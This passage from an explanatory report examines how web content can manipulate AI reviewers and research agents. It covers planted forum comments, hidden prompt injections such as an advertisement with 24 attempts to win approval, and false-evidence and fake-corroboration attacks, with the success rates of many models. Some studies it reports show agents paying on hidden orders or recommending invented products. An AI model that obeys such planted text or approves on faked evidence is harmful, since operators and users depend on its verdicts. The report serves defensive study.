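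Nearly every honest new product begins in a data void too, so a gate can't tell honest applicants from dishonest ones by counting results.

### Comments on pages that already rank

Well-known subjects already have plenty of pages about them, so a new one will probably rank too low to be found. But many of the pages that rank well accept contributions from the public. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied what happens when an attacker adds a short text to one of these pages, for instance as a comment on a popular Reddit thread.

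The researchers tested three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and searched through Google.

User-generated sites such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia supplied between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages that the agents retrieved, and Reddit accounted for more than half of those. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube product comparison for 11 different questions. An attacker doesn't need to guess how a user will phrase a question, because many phrasings lead to the same thread. Different agents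 also retrieved some of the same pages, so one comment could reach several agents.

Zhang and colleagues used software that sat between each agent and the search engine, and posted nothing on the live web. The software added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or service to a chosen page's snippet, but only if that page came up in the search results. The table shows what happened when they altered the snippet of one page per topic.

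| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report then named the product | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, as in the formula above. According to the abstract, between 38 and 51 per cent of the generated reports cited the attacker's content, but the detailed results show that this range is the middle column, the share of reports that named the product when the search had returned the altered page. Across all runs, the share was between 22 and 37 per cent. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* correctly applies the 38 to 51 per cent range to runs in which the agent retrieved the source.

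Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to between 33 and 46 per cent, mostly because the agents were more likely to come across at least one. Results also varied by topic. When the altered page appeared, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30 per cent. The researchers suspect that models are warier of unfamiliar cryptocurrencies.

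The simulation favoured the attacker by always showing the planted comment in the search snippet. A real search engine chooses which part of a page to show, and it might never choose a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without this advantage, in which the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage of about 130 words at the end. With three altered pages per topic, the agents named the product in 18 to 31 per cent of all runs. This result is probably the better guide to a gate that opens the pages it finds.

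The simulation couldn't show whether a comment would survive on a real forum, and the researchers didn't measure how often moderators delete such comments before a search engine records them. According to Tom's Guide, Reddit told 404 Media that it has fought spam and coordinated manipulation for two decades and has begun asking suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human. But after an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this attack on their forums. Zhang and colleagues then put 460 questions adapted from supplement forums to Co-STORM. The altered content came up for 21.5 per cent of the questions, and 10 per cent of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

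It's less clear how far this applies to commercial products. Attacking them would have meant planting falsehoods on the real web, so the researchers counted citations instead. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 per cent of its citations from user-generated sites, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 3 out of 748. GPT-4o-mini was also small and fairly old by 2026, and a stronger model might be harder to fool.

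These agents answered open questions, such as where to find the best Mexican food near Austin, while a gate usually asks about one named thing. A search for an obscure invoice reader is unlikely to bring up a busy thread about accounting software unless someone in the thread has mentioned that product. The comment route therefore matters more for well-known names, or when an agent searches the web for an invoice reader to use and then sends its choice to the gate.

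### Altering a source the gate trusts

When a gate reads only named sources, an attacker has to change what one of them publishes. The map edit that a16z crypto cites as an example did happen, but parts of the story around it remain unproven.

The map belongs to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that tracks the fighting in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a false Russian advance appeared on the map shortly before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, that the bet paid out, and that the advance then vanished. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, bettors had put $1.3 million into the market, and some who bet on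 a Russian capture stood to profit by up to 33,000 per cent.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that somebody made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and that staff removed it before the next day's work began. It doesn't mention betting. It dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time, but 10:48 UTC on 15 November was early morning in Washington. The published accounts therefore disagree about when the edit took place, and the suspicion of a link to the bet rests largely on timing. Responsible Statecraft adds that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and that an unnamed source said the researcher had been fired. The institute didn't confirm this, and neither news report shows that the person who edited the map had bet on the outcome.

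The institute now puts a note on the map while its staff are changing it and another when the day's version is final. A gate that relied on the map would need to look for the second note, because before then the map could be wrong even if nobody had tampered with it.

In March 2026, bettors tried to change a source by threatening its author, who describes the episode in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026). Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, had reported that an Iranian missile struck open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Polymarket users had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. People who had bet on No wanted Fabian to write that the missile had been intercepted. They first sent polite emails, then offered him money,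 and finally sent death threats that mentioned his parents and siblings.

Fabian refused and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an interview with *The Washington Post*, reports that Fabian was frightened enough to at least consider revising the story. Fabian worries that another journalist might accept a share of the winnings.

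Someone also forged a screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted, which was the correction the bettors wanted. The screenshot circulated on X, while the real article stayed unchanged. A gate restricted to *The Times of Israel* would have missed the forgery, but one that searched more widely might have found it and concluded that the newspaper was about to retract its report.

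In a suspected case in Paris, the false data would have come from a weather sensor rather than from someone writing on a website. Polymarket takes bets on the city's daily temperature, and in April 2026 the sensor recorded a sudden jump that another sensor in Paris did not. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on the affected contracts was more than double the usual volume, and that the national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. NPR (2026) reports that a Polymarket trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The investigation was still open at the time, and tampering had not been confirmed.

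None of these accounts mentions a language model deciding a bet. But a model that checked the map or the temperature record while it was wrong would have found false data on the correct site, from the publisher it had been told to trust. Comparing that data with a second map or another sensor might have exposed the problem. Responsible Statecraft describes bettors checking an earlier disputed change to the institute's map against two rival maps of the war, neither of which showed the change.

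## Can a web page give the gate orders?

A planted page that the gate's model reads can contain orders, such as an instruction to approve the add-on, and a language model cannot reliably tell these from its operator's orders. Thousands of web pages already contain instructions meant for AI systems, and one scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. But strong models now ignore nearly all of the simple orders planted so far. This route mainly threatens gates that run on weaker models or face a skilled and patient attacker.

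### Why a model can mistake a page for its instructions

A bank's software can store a payment's message without running it as a command, because it keeps code separate from data. A language model lacks that separation. The software around a gate's model joins the operator's instructions, the add-on's details and the search results into one text, and the model produces its verdict by continuing that text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to this design, which has no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data.

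Developers can make the boundary clearer by training models to rank an operator's instructions above anything on a web page, and by training them on examples of attacks. An operator can also mark off the untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting, although the marks are only more text in the model's input. According to Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this kind of training has reduced the known threats "to some extent". Google's security team doesn't expect a complete fix. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

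### Text that only software reads

A shopper would probably notice an order to an AI reviewer in the middle of a product page, so most people who plant one hide it. The file behind a web page contains text that a browser doesn't display, including notes and labels for other software. Styling rules can also hide text from people, for example by making it too small to read or the same colour as the background. A web server can also send text in headers, short lines of technical information that arrive before the page and that browsers don't show.

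Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners were using white text on a white background to fool search engines 25 years ago. Such text can reach a language model because search tools often convert a page to plain text first, and a simple converter ignores the styling. Saxton (2026) tested this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI assistants, five of them invisible to visitors. The converter dropped two of the hidden instructions and passed on the other four, three of them hidden, as ordinary page text.

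Hiding an order on a web page matters less when an AI gate reads the page, because nobody looks at it before the decision. But hiding the order still keeps it from customers, moderators and later investigators. A server that can tell bots from people could also send the order only to bots, so an investigator might not receive the same page. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found 136 sites whose headers labelled the visiting web crawler as an AI bot.

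### The advertisement with 24 hidden attempts

The clearest attack on a gate is a web page advertising military glasses, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025 and analysed in more detail in March 2026. The page offered a fake discount and displayed invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement.

Some of the hidden text tried to replace the reviewer's instructions, and some falsely claimed that the advertisement had already been validated. A false claim of earlier approval acts as evidence as well as an order, so the page used two of the routes into a gate. Its author hid the text in many ways and labelled the methods in the code. Unit 42 explains that only one attempt needs to get past a filter. Repeated attempts were unusual, since about three-quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data contained only one injected instruction.

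Nobody has shown that any of the 24 attempts worked. Unit 42 says it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed advertisement reviewer, and it does not name any platform that approved the page. An AI reviewer may have followed the page's instructions without anyone outside the company finding out, or no AI reviewer may ever have read the page.

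Unit 42 graded the severity of the attacks by what the attackers intended, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. Readers could easily think this one did, since Unit 42's heading calls the case a "bypass" and its summary calls it an "evasion", a word that VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* (2026) repeats. Intelligibberish's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked in the Wild* (2026) goes further and presents Unit 42's findings as completed hijackings.

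Attempts to get content past an AI moderator made up 9.5 per cent of the injections in Unit 42's data, according to the article's text. The description of its chart gives 5.5 per cent, but the chart's shares would then total 95.5 per cent, so the higher figure is probably right. *Adversarial deception* (2026), by Cloudflare, which runs other companies' websites and code on its network, reports that in March 2026 it found customers' scripts with hidden instructions meant to influence its detection systems.

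The advertisement reviewer and Cloudflare's detection systems both check material that the applicant supplies. A gate that searches the open web would usually find other pages besides the applicant's, but an order on the applicant's page could still work, because the model reads all the pages as one text.

### How common are planted orders?

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After checking the matches by hand, they had 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 sites. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions, of which 87 per cent were invisible to visitors.

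Few of the people who wrote these instructions wanted anything like a gate's approval. More than half of the instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them output nonsense. Many others were meant to stop companies from reusing a site's text or to expose bots posing as people. Only about one in ten were meant to improve somebody's reputation, including 502 instructions to give positive reviews.

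Site operators had put such orders on their own sites in about 81 per cent of the study's Common Crawl cases, while comments and other user contributions accounted for less than 2 per cent. If the pattern is the same on the pages that gates read, an order to approve an add-on is more likely to be on its publisher's own page than in a stranger's comment.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search for prompt injections in several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Software looked for common phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions included pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but little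 sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so the growth could be from a small base.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week of April 2026. Its researchers went looking for attacks, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of them. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A sample collected this way shows that attacks exist but not how common they are. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

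Sewani argues that the danger depends on what an AI system can do. A model that only summarises pages is a low risk, while one that can send email or make payments is a valuable target. A gate's model may only be able to approve or refuse, but that is the decision an applicant wants to control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists systems that review pages for advertising or moderation among those exposed.

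Press coverage exaggerated these April reports too. TechForge (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) described attacks "being executed against production AI systems". Google had scanned stored pages, so it couldn't observe what happened when an agent read them.

Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, looked only at headers. The sample was 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl. Nearly 8,000 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, but most of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as a file of guidance for agents. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

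All of these counts are probably too low. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. The archive also wouldn't contain instructions that a server sends only to particular agents. Criminal interest may also be growing. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

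Even a perfect count wouldn't give the chance that a particular gate meets a planted order. The gate searches for the applicant by name rather than reading random pages, and a dishonest applicant will put the order where the gate will look.

### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they found had any effect. They picked 100 different instructions at random and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each summary to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of doing its task.

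| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous form, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. A model that reads the page's code can see that a sentence was invisible to visitors, but in plain text that sentence looks like any other. The low figures for the code and the full response are partly misleading, because these inputs were often too long for a model to handle, and it failed before it could obey any instruction.

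Small models followed 8 per cent of the instructions in plain text. Medium, large and commercial models followed between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. Commercial models flagged the attack most often, in a quarter of all their runs. But in six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

A gate might do better or worse than these models. Many of the instructions were to produce something bizarre, such as a string of random numbers, which is easy to recognise as unrelated to the model's task. An order to approve an add-on could be harder to spot, because the gate's model might approve it anyway. But an operator can tell a gate's model to expect deception, whereas these models had only been asked for a summary.

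Chen and colleagues tested models on recommending products, a task closer to a gate's, and found an even lower rate. Hidden orders succeeded in 2 of 572 cases (0.3 per cent), once with Gemini 3 Flash and once with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They never worked on the other 11 models, which included two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

Zscaler, another security company, took its examples from live attacks. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, tested 26 models on two malicious sites. One site posed as documentation for programming software and contained hidden instructions to buy a $3 licence. The researchers gave an agent a web browser and a payment tool with no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

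The test took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money. According to SC Media, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. These payments are therefore no evidence that any real agent paid as the site asked.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling models to treat it as genuine. The researchers asked each model which addresses were trustworthy, which is close to what a gate does. When they also supplied the real DeBank site, every model rejected the fake. When they supplied other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake. When they supplied only the fake page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it. A gate checking a new add-on often faces this last situation, because the publisher's page may be the only one about it.

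These results don't show whether the models obeyed the hidden orders or just believed what they read. The fake DeBank page also contained false evidence, including a label that named the real company's site as its publisher, and the licence page openly displayed the same payment options to human visitors. Zscaler doesn't report any runs with the hidden orders removed.

Andrews's experiment shows that an operator's wording can strongly affect whether a model obeys orders on a website. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by putting test orders in a site's headers. By default, the models found the orders and ignored them. But in nine runs the prompt asked them to do whatever the site directed, and in seven of those they carried out the orders. An operator could make the same mistake with a gate, for example by telling the model to follow a publisher's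 instructions for verifying a file.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

AI companies run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards show steady progress against prompt injection. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it reports that the model's largest gain over Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of agents' safety was in resistance to prompt injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the September card, notes another improvement. The November card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still has a separate section on prompt injection.

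The review of the September card also mentions a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was too ready to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. This finding comes from general tests of the model's behaviour, not from tests with web pages. But the advertisement for military glasses relied on a false claim of authorisation when it posed as already validated, so an operator should test for this weakness separately.

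Older figures show how much a test's result can depend on the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed none of the 44 hidden orders from Chen and colleagues. But *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises Anthropic's tests of models that operate a web browser, in which attacks on the same model succeeded in 55 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and 4 per cent with them. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026, the rates were 0.7 per cent without the safeguards and zero with them.

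The gap between zero and 55 per cent probably has two causes. An agent that operates a browser has more ways to go wrong than a model that reads ten search results. Chen and colleagues also used a fixed set of texts, while a company's testers usually look for attacks that work. A model that ignores every order in a public test may therefore still obey one from somebody who has studied the model.

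Among the models from other companies, Gemini 3 Flash stands out because it failed in both Chen and colleagues' tests and Zscaler's payment test. It is fast and inexpensive, so it might appeal to an operator who needs thousands of decisions a day.

### How much of the risk to a gate comes from orders?

Planted orders are probably a small part of the risk for a gate that runs on a strong current model. Those now on the web are mostly crude, and such a model rarely follows them. False statements are more promising for an attacker. When Chen and colleagues hid invented facts where they had previously hidden orders, the average success rate rose from 0.3 to 2.4 per cent. It was far higher when the false evidence was in plain view.

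The risk is larger for a gate that uses a small model, especially if its search tool returns plain text. An 8 per cent chance that the gate follows a web page's instructions would be unacceptable where one false approval can expose a company's bank credentials.

Even a very low rate offers limited protection if an applicant can keep coming back. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

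1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.3 per cent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. The real figure would be lower if the model kept rejecting similar orders for the same reason, and higher if the attacker learned from each refusal. A scammer who can submit the same advertisement from many accounts has a better chance than a publisher whose add-on gets a single review.

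An order can also affect a gate without persuading the model to approve anything. Disruption was the most common aim in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. A model that outputs nonsense leaves the gate without a verdict to act on, and a page that is too long for the model can have the same effect. In either case the gate uses its default, so a gate that fails open will approve the action.

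## Can planted pages persuade a gate without giving it orders?

A planted page can sway a gate's model with false evidence instead of orders. It can praise the invoice reader, describe a security audit that never took place, or pose as a research institute. In most tests, language models accept such evidence far more often than they obey planted orders. A few models resist it well, but a model that does so in one test may not in another.

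### Why there is no order to refuse

Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't stop a false review from influencing it, because the review contains no instructions. The operator has asked the model to find out what people say about the add-on, so a model that gives the review weight is following that request.

Chen and colleagues argue that false evidence affects the model's own assessments, such as how authoritative a source is and how many sources agree, whereas most safety training deals with instructions. Their clearest support is the test in which they replaced hidden orders with hidden false facts. With Gemini 3 Flash, successful attacks rose from one to eight out of 44 cases.

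Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, found a similar weakness without using search. They gave models false claims based on altered news stories and asked them to rate their belief in each one from 1 to 5. GPT-5 rated the subtlest claims 1.94 on average without support and 3.91 with fabricated evidence. Across all the models, belief rose by 93 per cent on average. In 29 per cent of cases the model's advice also became riskier, for example by urging immediate action instead of waiting for confirmation. This was a severe test, because the researchers had designed the evidence to be hard to disprove.

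### Six attacks on 13 models

For their SearchGEO test, Chen and colleagues wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. One asked which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question, they invented a product or service that an attacker might want the model to recommend. The models read stored Google results in which the researchers had replaced either the first result or the first three with planted items. A model that searched for something less closely related to the question got clean results, so it had a chance to find honest material.

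Each model answered every question seven times, once under each of six attacks and once with no attack. That made 308 answers per model and 4,004 in all. Another language model judged whether each answer recommended the invented product, and a hedged recommendation counted as a success for the attacker. None of the 572 answers without an attack recommended an invented product, so the planted items almost certainly caused the recommendations in the others.

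| What the researchers planted | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden orders | 0.3% | 2.3% (Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash) |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| A false snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| One false authority | 14.2% | 27.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| False agreement among three sources | 24.8% | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
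| A false authority that two other pages cite | 37.2% | 75.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

The last two attacks used three planted results instead of one and pushed out three genuine results. Some of their extra success may therefore come from the number of pages rather than the kind of deception.

The choice of model mattered more than anything else. Across all six attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged 13.4 per cent. Smaller models usually did worse than larger ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash failed about twice as often as its V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues warn that customers who choose a cheaper model can get a less safe one without noticing. But more expensive models aren't always safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 21.2 per cent of cases, including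 some that cheaper Gemini models handled correctly.

The most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as apparently coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini, which failed in only 0.8 per cent of cases, seldom searched more than once, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. That works for antivirus programs, because a model has learned the names of the established products, but it can't work for an add-on that appeared last week. This may be why the same model accepted every made-up add-on in the installation test.

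Success also varied by subject. The false authority with two pages citing it worked in 66 per cent of cases on consumer technology, 42 per cent on law, 23 per cent on health and 18 per cent on finance. Consumer technology, which covered products such as password managers and VPN services, is the closest of the four to the decisions a software gate makes.

### Why agreement is so persuasive

Agreement among sources is good evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose again that a gate should approve the invoice reader only if the probability of harm is below 1 per cent. Before reading any reviews, the model puts that probability at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a favourable review is three times as likely for a sound add-on as for a harmful one. Each independent review then divides the odds of harm by three:

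1:9 → 1:27 → 1:81 → 1:243

As probabilities, these are 10, 3.6, 1.2 and 0.4 per cent, so the third review gets the add-on approved. If one person wrote all three reviews, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 3.6 per cent or higher. A model that treats them as the work of three people will approve an add-on it should refuse.

Chen and colleagues tested for this mistake by varying the number of planted sources that Gemini 3 Flash read. When the sources appeared unrelated, the attack succeeded in 39 per cent of cases with one source, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Showing the model up to three copies of a single institutional source hardly changed the success rate. The model apparently discounted repeated copies of a source but not different-looking pages by the same author.

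This test covered only the most vulnerable model and 44 questions. The same arrangement of three agreeing sources succeeded in 73 per cent of cases in the main test and 77 per cent here, so differences of a few points mean little. The repeated source was also a different kind of page from those in the agreement test, so the comparison is imperfect. But the rise from 39 to 77 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

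Position in the search results made little difference. Three agreeing sources succeeded in 77 per cent of cases at the top, 64 per cent in the middle and 77 per cent at the bottom, a variation that chance could explain. An operator therefore can't assume that a planted page does less harm when it ranks lower in the results.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, got a different result on the number of sources. They gave false documents to two open-source research agents, each running on three different models, and counted how many final reports adopted the false conclusion. No reports did so without a planted document, 54.7 per cent did with one, and only 61.0 per cent did with three. Five documents brought no further increase. Google's Gemini Deep Research behaved more like Gemini 3 Flash at first. Its rate rose from 27 per cent with one document to 54 per cent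 with three, then levelled off.

The most likely explanation is that once one document is impressive enough, the others add little. By default, Zhu and colleagues made their documents look like research papers from prestigious institutions. When they attributed the documents to obscure institutions instead, adoption fell from 61.0 to 46.2 per cent on the open-source agents and from 54 to 8 per cent on Gemini Deep Research. Both experiments count against a rule that approves an add-on once a fixed number of sources praise it.

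Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models to check every document, and all five classed each one as misleading. Three of those models then ran the agents that accepted the documents' claims. A model can apparently detect a falsehood when checking is its whole task, and still rely on it when the task is to answer something else.

### When an attack fails but the answer still moves

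An answer can move towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0, for full agreement with a correct reference answer, to 1, for full adoption of the attacker's claim. They then subtracted the same model's score on the same question without an attack. If the difference was at least 0.3, they counted the answer as partly shifted even though the attack had officially failed.

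That happened in 15.0 per cent of the failed attacks that used a false authority and pages citing it, 9.6 per cent of those with one false authority, and 8.8 per cent of those with false agreement. For failed hidden orders the rate was 2.5 per cent. Since hidden orders almost never worked, 2.5 per cent is probably close to the ordinary variation between runs, and the higher rates reflect real influence. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended an invented product, shifted in 8 of its 264 attacked answers.

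Most failed attacks had no such effect. The average change across all failed attacks was close to zero, and some models became more cautious after reading planted material. Of the 183 partial shifts, 75 were in finance, which also had the fewest successes, so counting only successes would make finance look safer than it was.

A slightly warmer description of a product may not lead a shopper to act, but a shift that small could change a gate's decision on an add-on near the approval threshold.

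### One bad page among good ones

The weakness was already clear in 2025, when *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues) tested 17 models on 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, prompt injection, hidden advertising, bias and harmful output. The test added one unreliable page after five genuine results, and only in the model's first search.

GPT-4.1-mini did worst, giving the unsafe answer in 90.5 per cent of cases when software ran one search and handed it the results. It failed in 57.4 per cent of cases when it could plan its own searches and reflect on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 4.6 per cent. In the simplest set-up, misinformation succeeded in 72.9 per cent of cases on average and prompt injection in 55.3 per cent, a much narrower gap than Chen and colleagues found a year later. Models may have become better at refusing orders without becoming equally sceptical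 of factual claims, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different pages and mostly different models.

Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the planted page had already misled a small model, so their percentages overstate the effect of an average bad page. They present the figures as a measure of susceptibility, not of how often deployed systems fail. They also found problems on the ordinary web, with no attacker involved. About 4 per cent of 8,933 highly ranked results came from content farms or similar sites. When a small model answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search, its answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

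Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, replaced the real web with thousands of generated, linked articles about four imaginary worlds, so that models could not answer from memory. They wrote 587 questions with known answers. In the attacked runs, one convincing false article appeared at the top of the first search's results. The models could search and read without limit.

With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, a net loss of about seven in ten of its correct answers. The older o3 fell from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent and GPT-4o from 27.2 to 3.8 per cent. The models did little extra checking. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page requests per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, and it remained confident in its wrong answers. The correct answers could still be found, since people who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98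 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and Shah and Ozgur gave them no advice about doubtful sources. But the imaginary worlds resemble a gate's situation, because a model has no stored knowledge of a new add-on either.

Across these experiments, one false page can outweigh several honest ones, though models differ enormously in how often this happens. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models trust the top result too much, but their main experiment can't test this because the false article always came first, and the other evidence is against it. Dong and colleagues put their page last and it still did great damage, Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect of rank, and Zhu and colleagues got nearly identical results from the front and the back of the list.

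### Do newer models do better?

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten newer models on 120 shopping questions. They planted pages that described invented brands but contained no instructions. They then made the presentation more convincing while keeping the brand, the false claim and the number of pages the same. The table gives the share of answers from three of the strongest models that favoured an invented brand after the model had come across it.

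| | Bare claim | Claim in a natural-looking article | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |

The three rates, averaged over all ten models, were 43, 48 and 51 per cent. The models' ability to recognise suspicious evidence changed more, falling from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 2. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that attackers now target cross-checking because it is such a natural defence.

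Claude Opus 4.8 scored above zero in Bi and colleagues' test, although it is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored zero in Chen and colleagues' test. The tests differ too much to show that Claude got worse. Bi and colleagues counted even a remark that a brand was "worth considering", and an extra name may fit more easily into a list of fitness trackers than into medical advice. Still, an operator who chose a model because it scored zero in one test would be taking a risk.

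Reasoning before answering seems to help. When Bi and colleagues switched it on, Kimi-K3's failure rate fell from 47.8 to 38.1 per cent, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 50.3 to 34.2 per cent. This is better evidence than Wan and colleagues' earlier finding that a reasoning model was more easily persuaded, because Bi and colleagues changed only the reasoning setting, while Wan and colleagues compared different models.

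### True pages can mislead too

A manipulator may not need to lie. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave search agents accurate pages that answered a slightly different question than the one asked. In one example, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture finds a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and answers with that film.

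The researchers tested three models on four sets of 100 questions. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. But Gemini 3 Flash improved by 9 points on one set, apparently because it used the neighbouring facts as clues.

The average loss is much smaller than with false pages, but the pages that caused it would pass a fact-check. For the invoice reader, such a page could be a genuine audit of an earlier version, or honest praise for another product with a similar name. The model has to detect that the evidence is about a different version or product.

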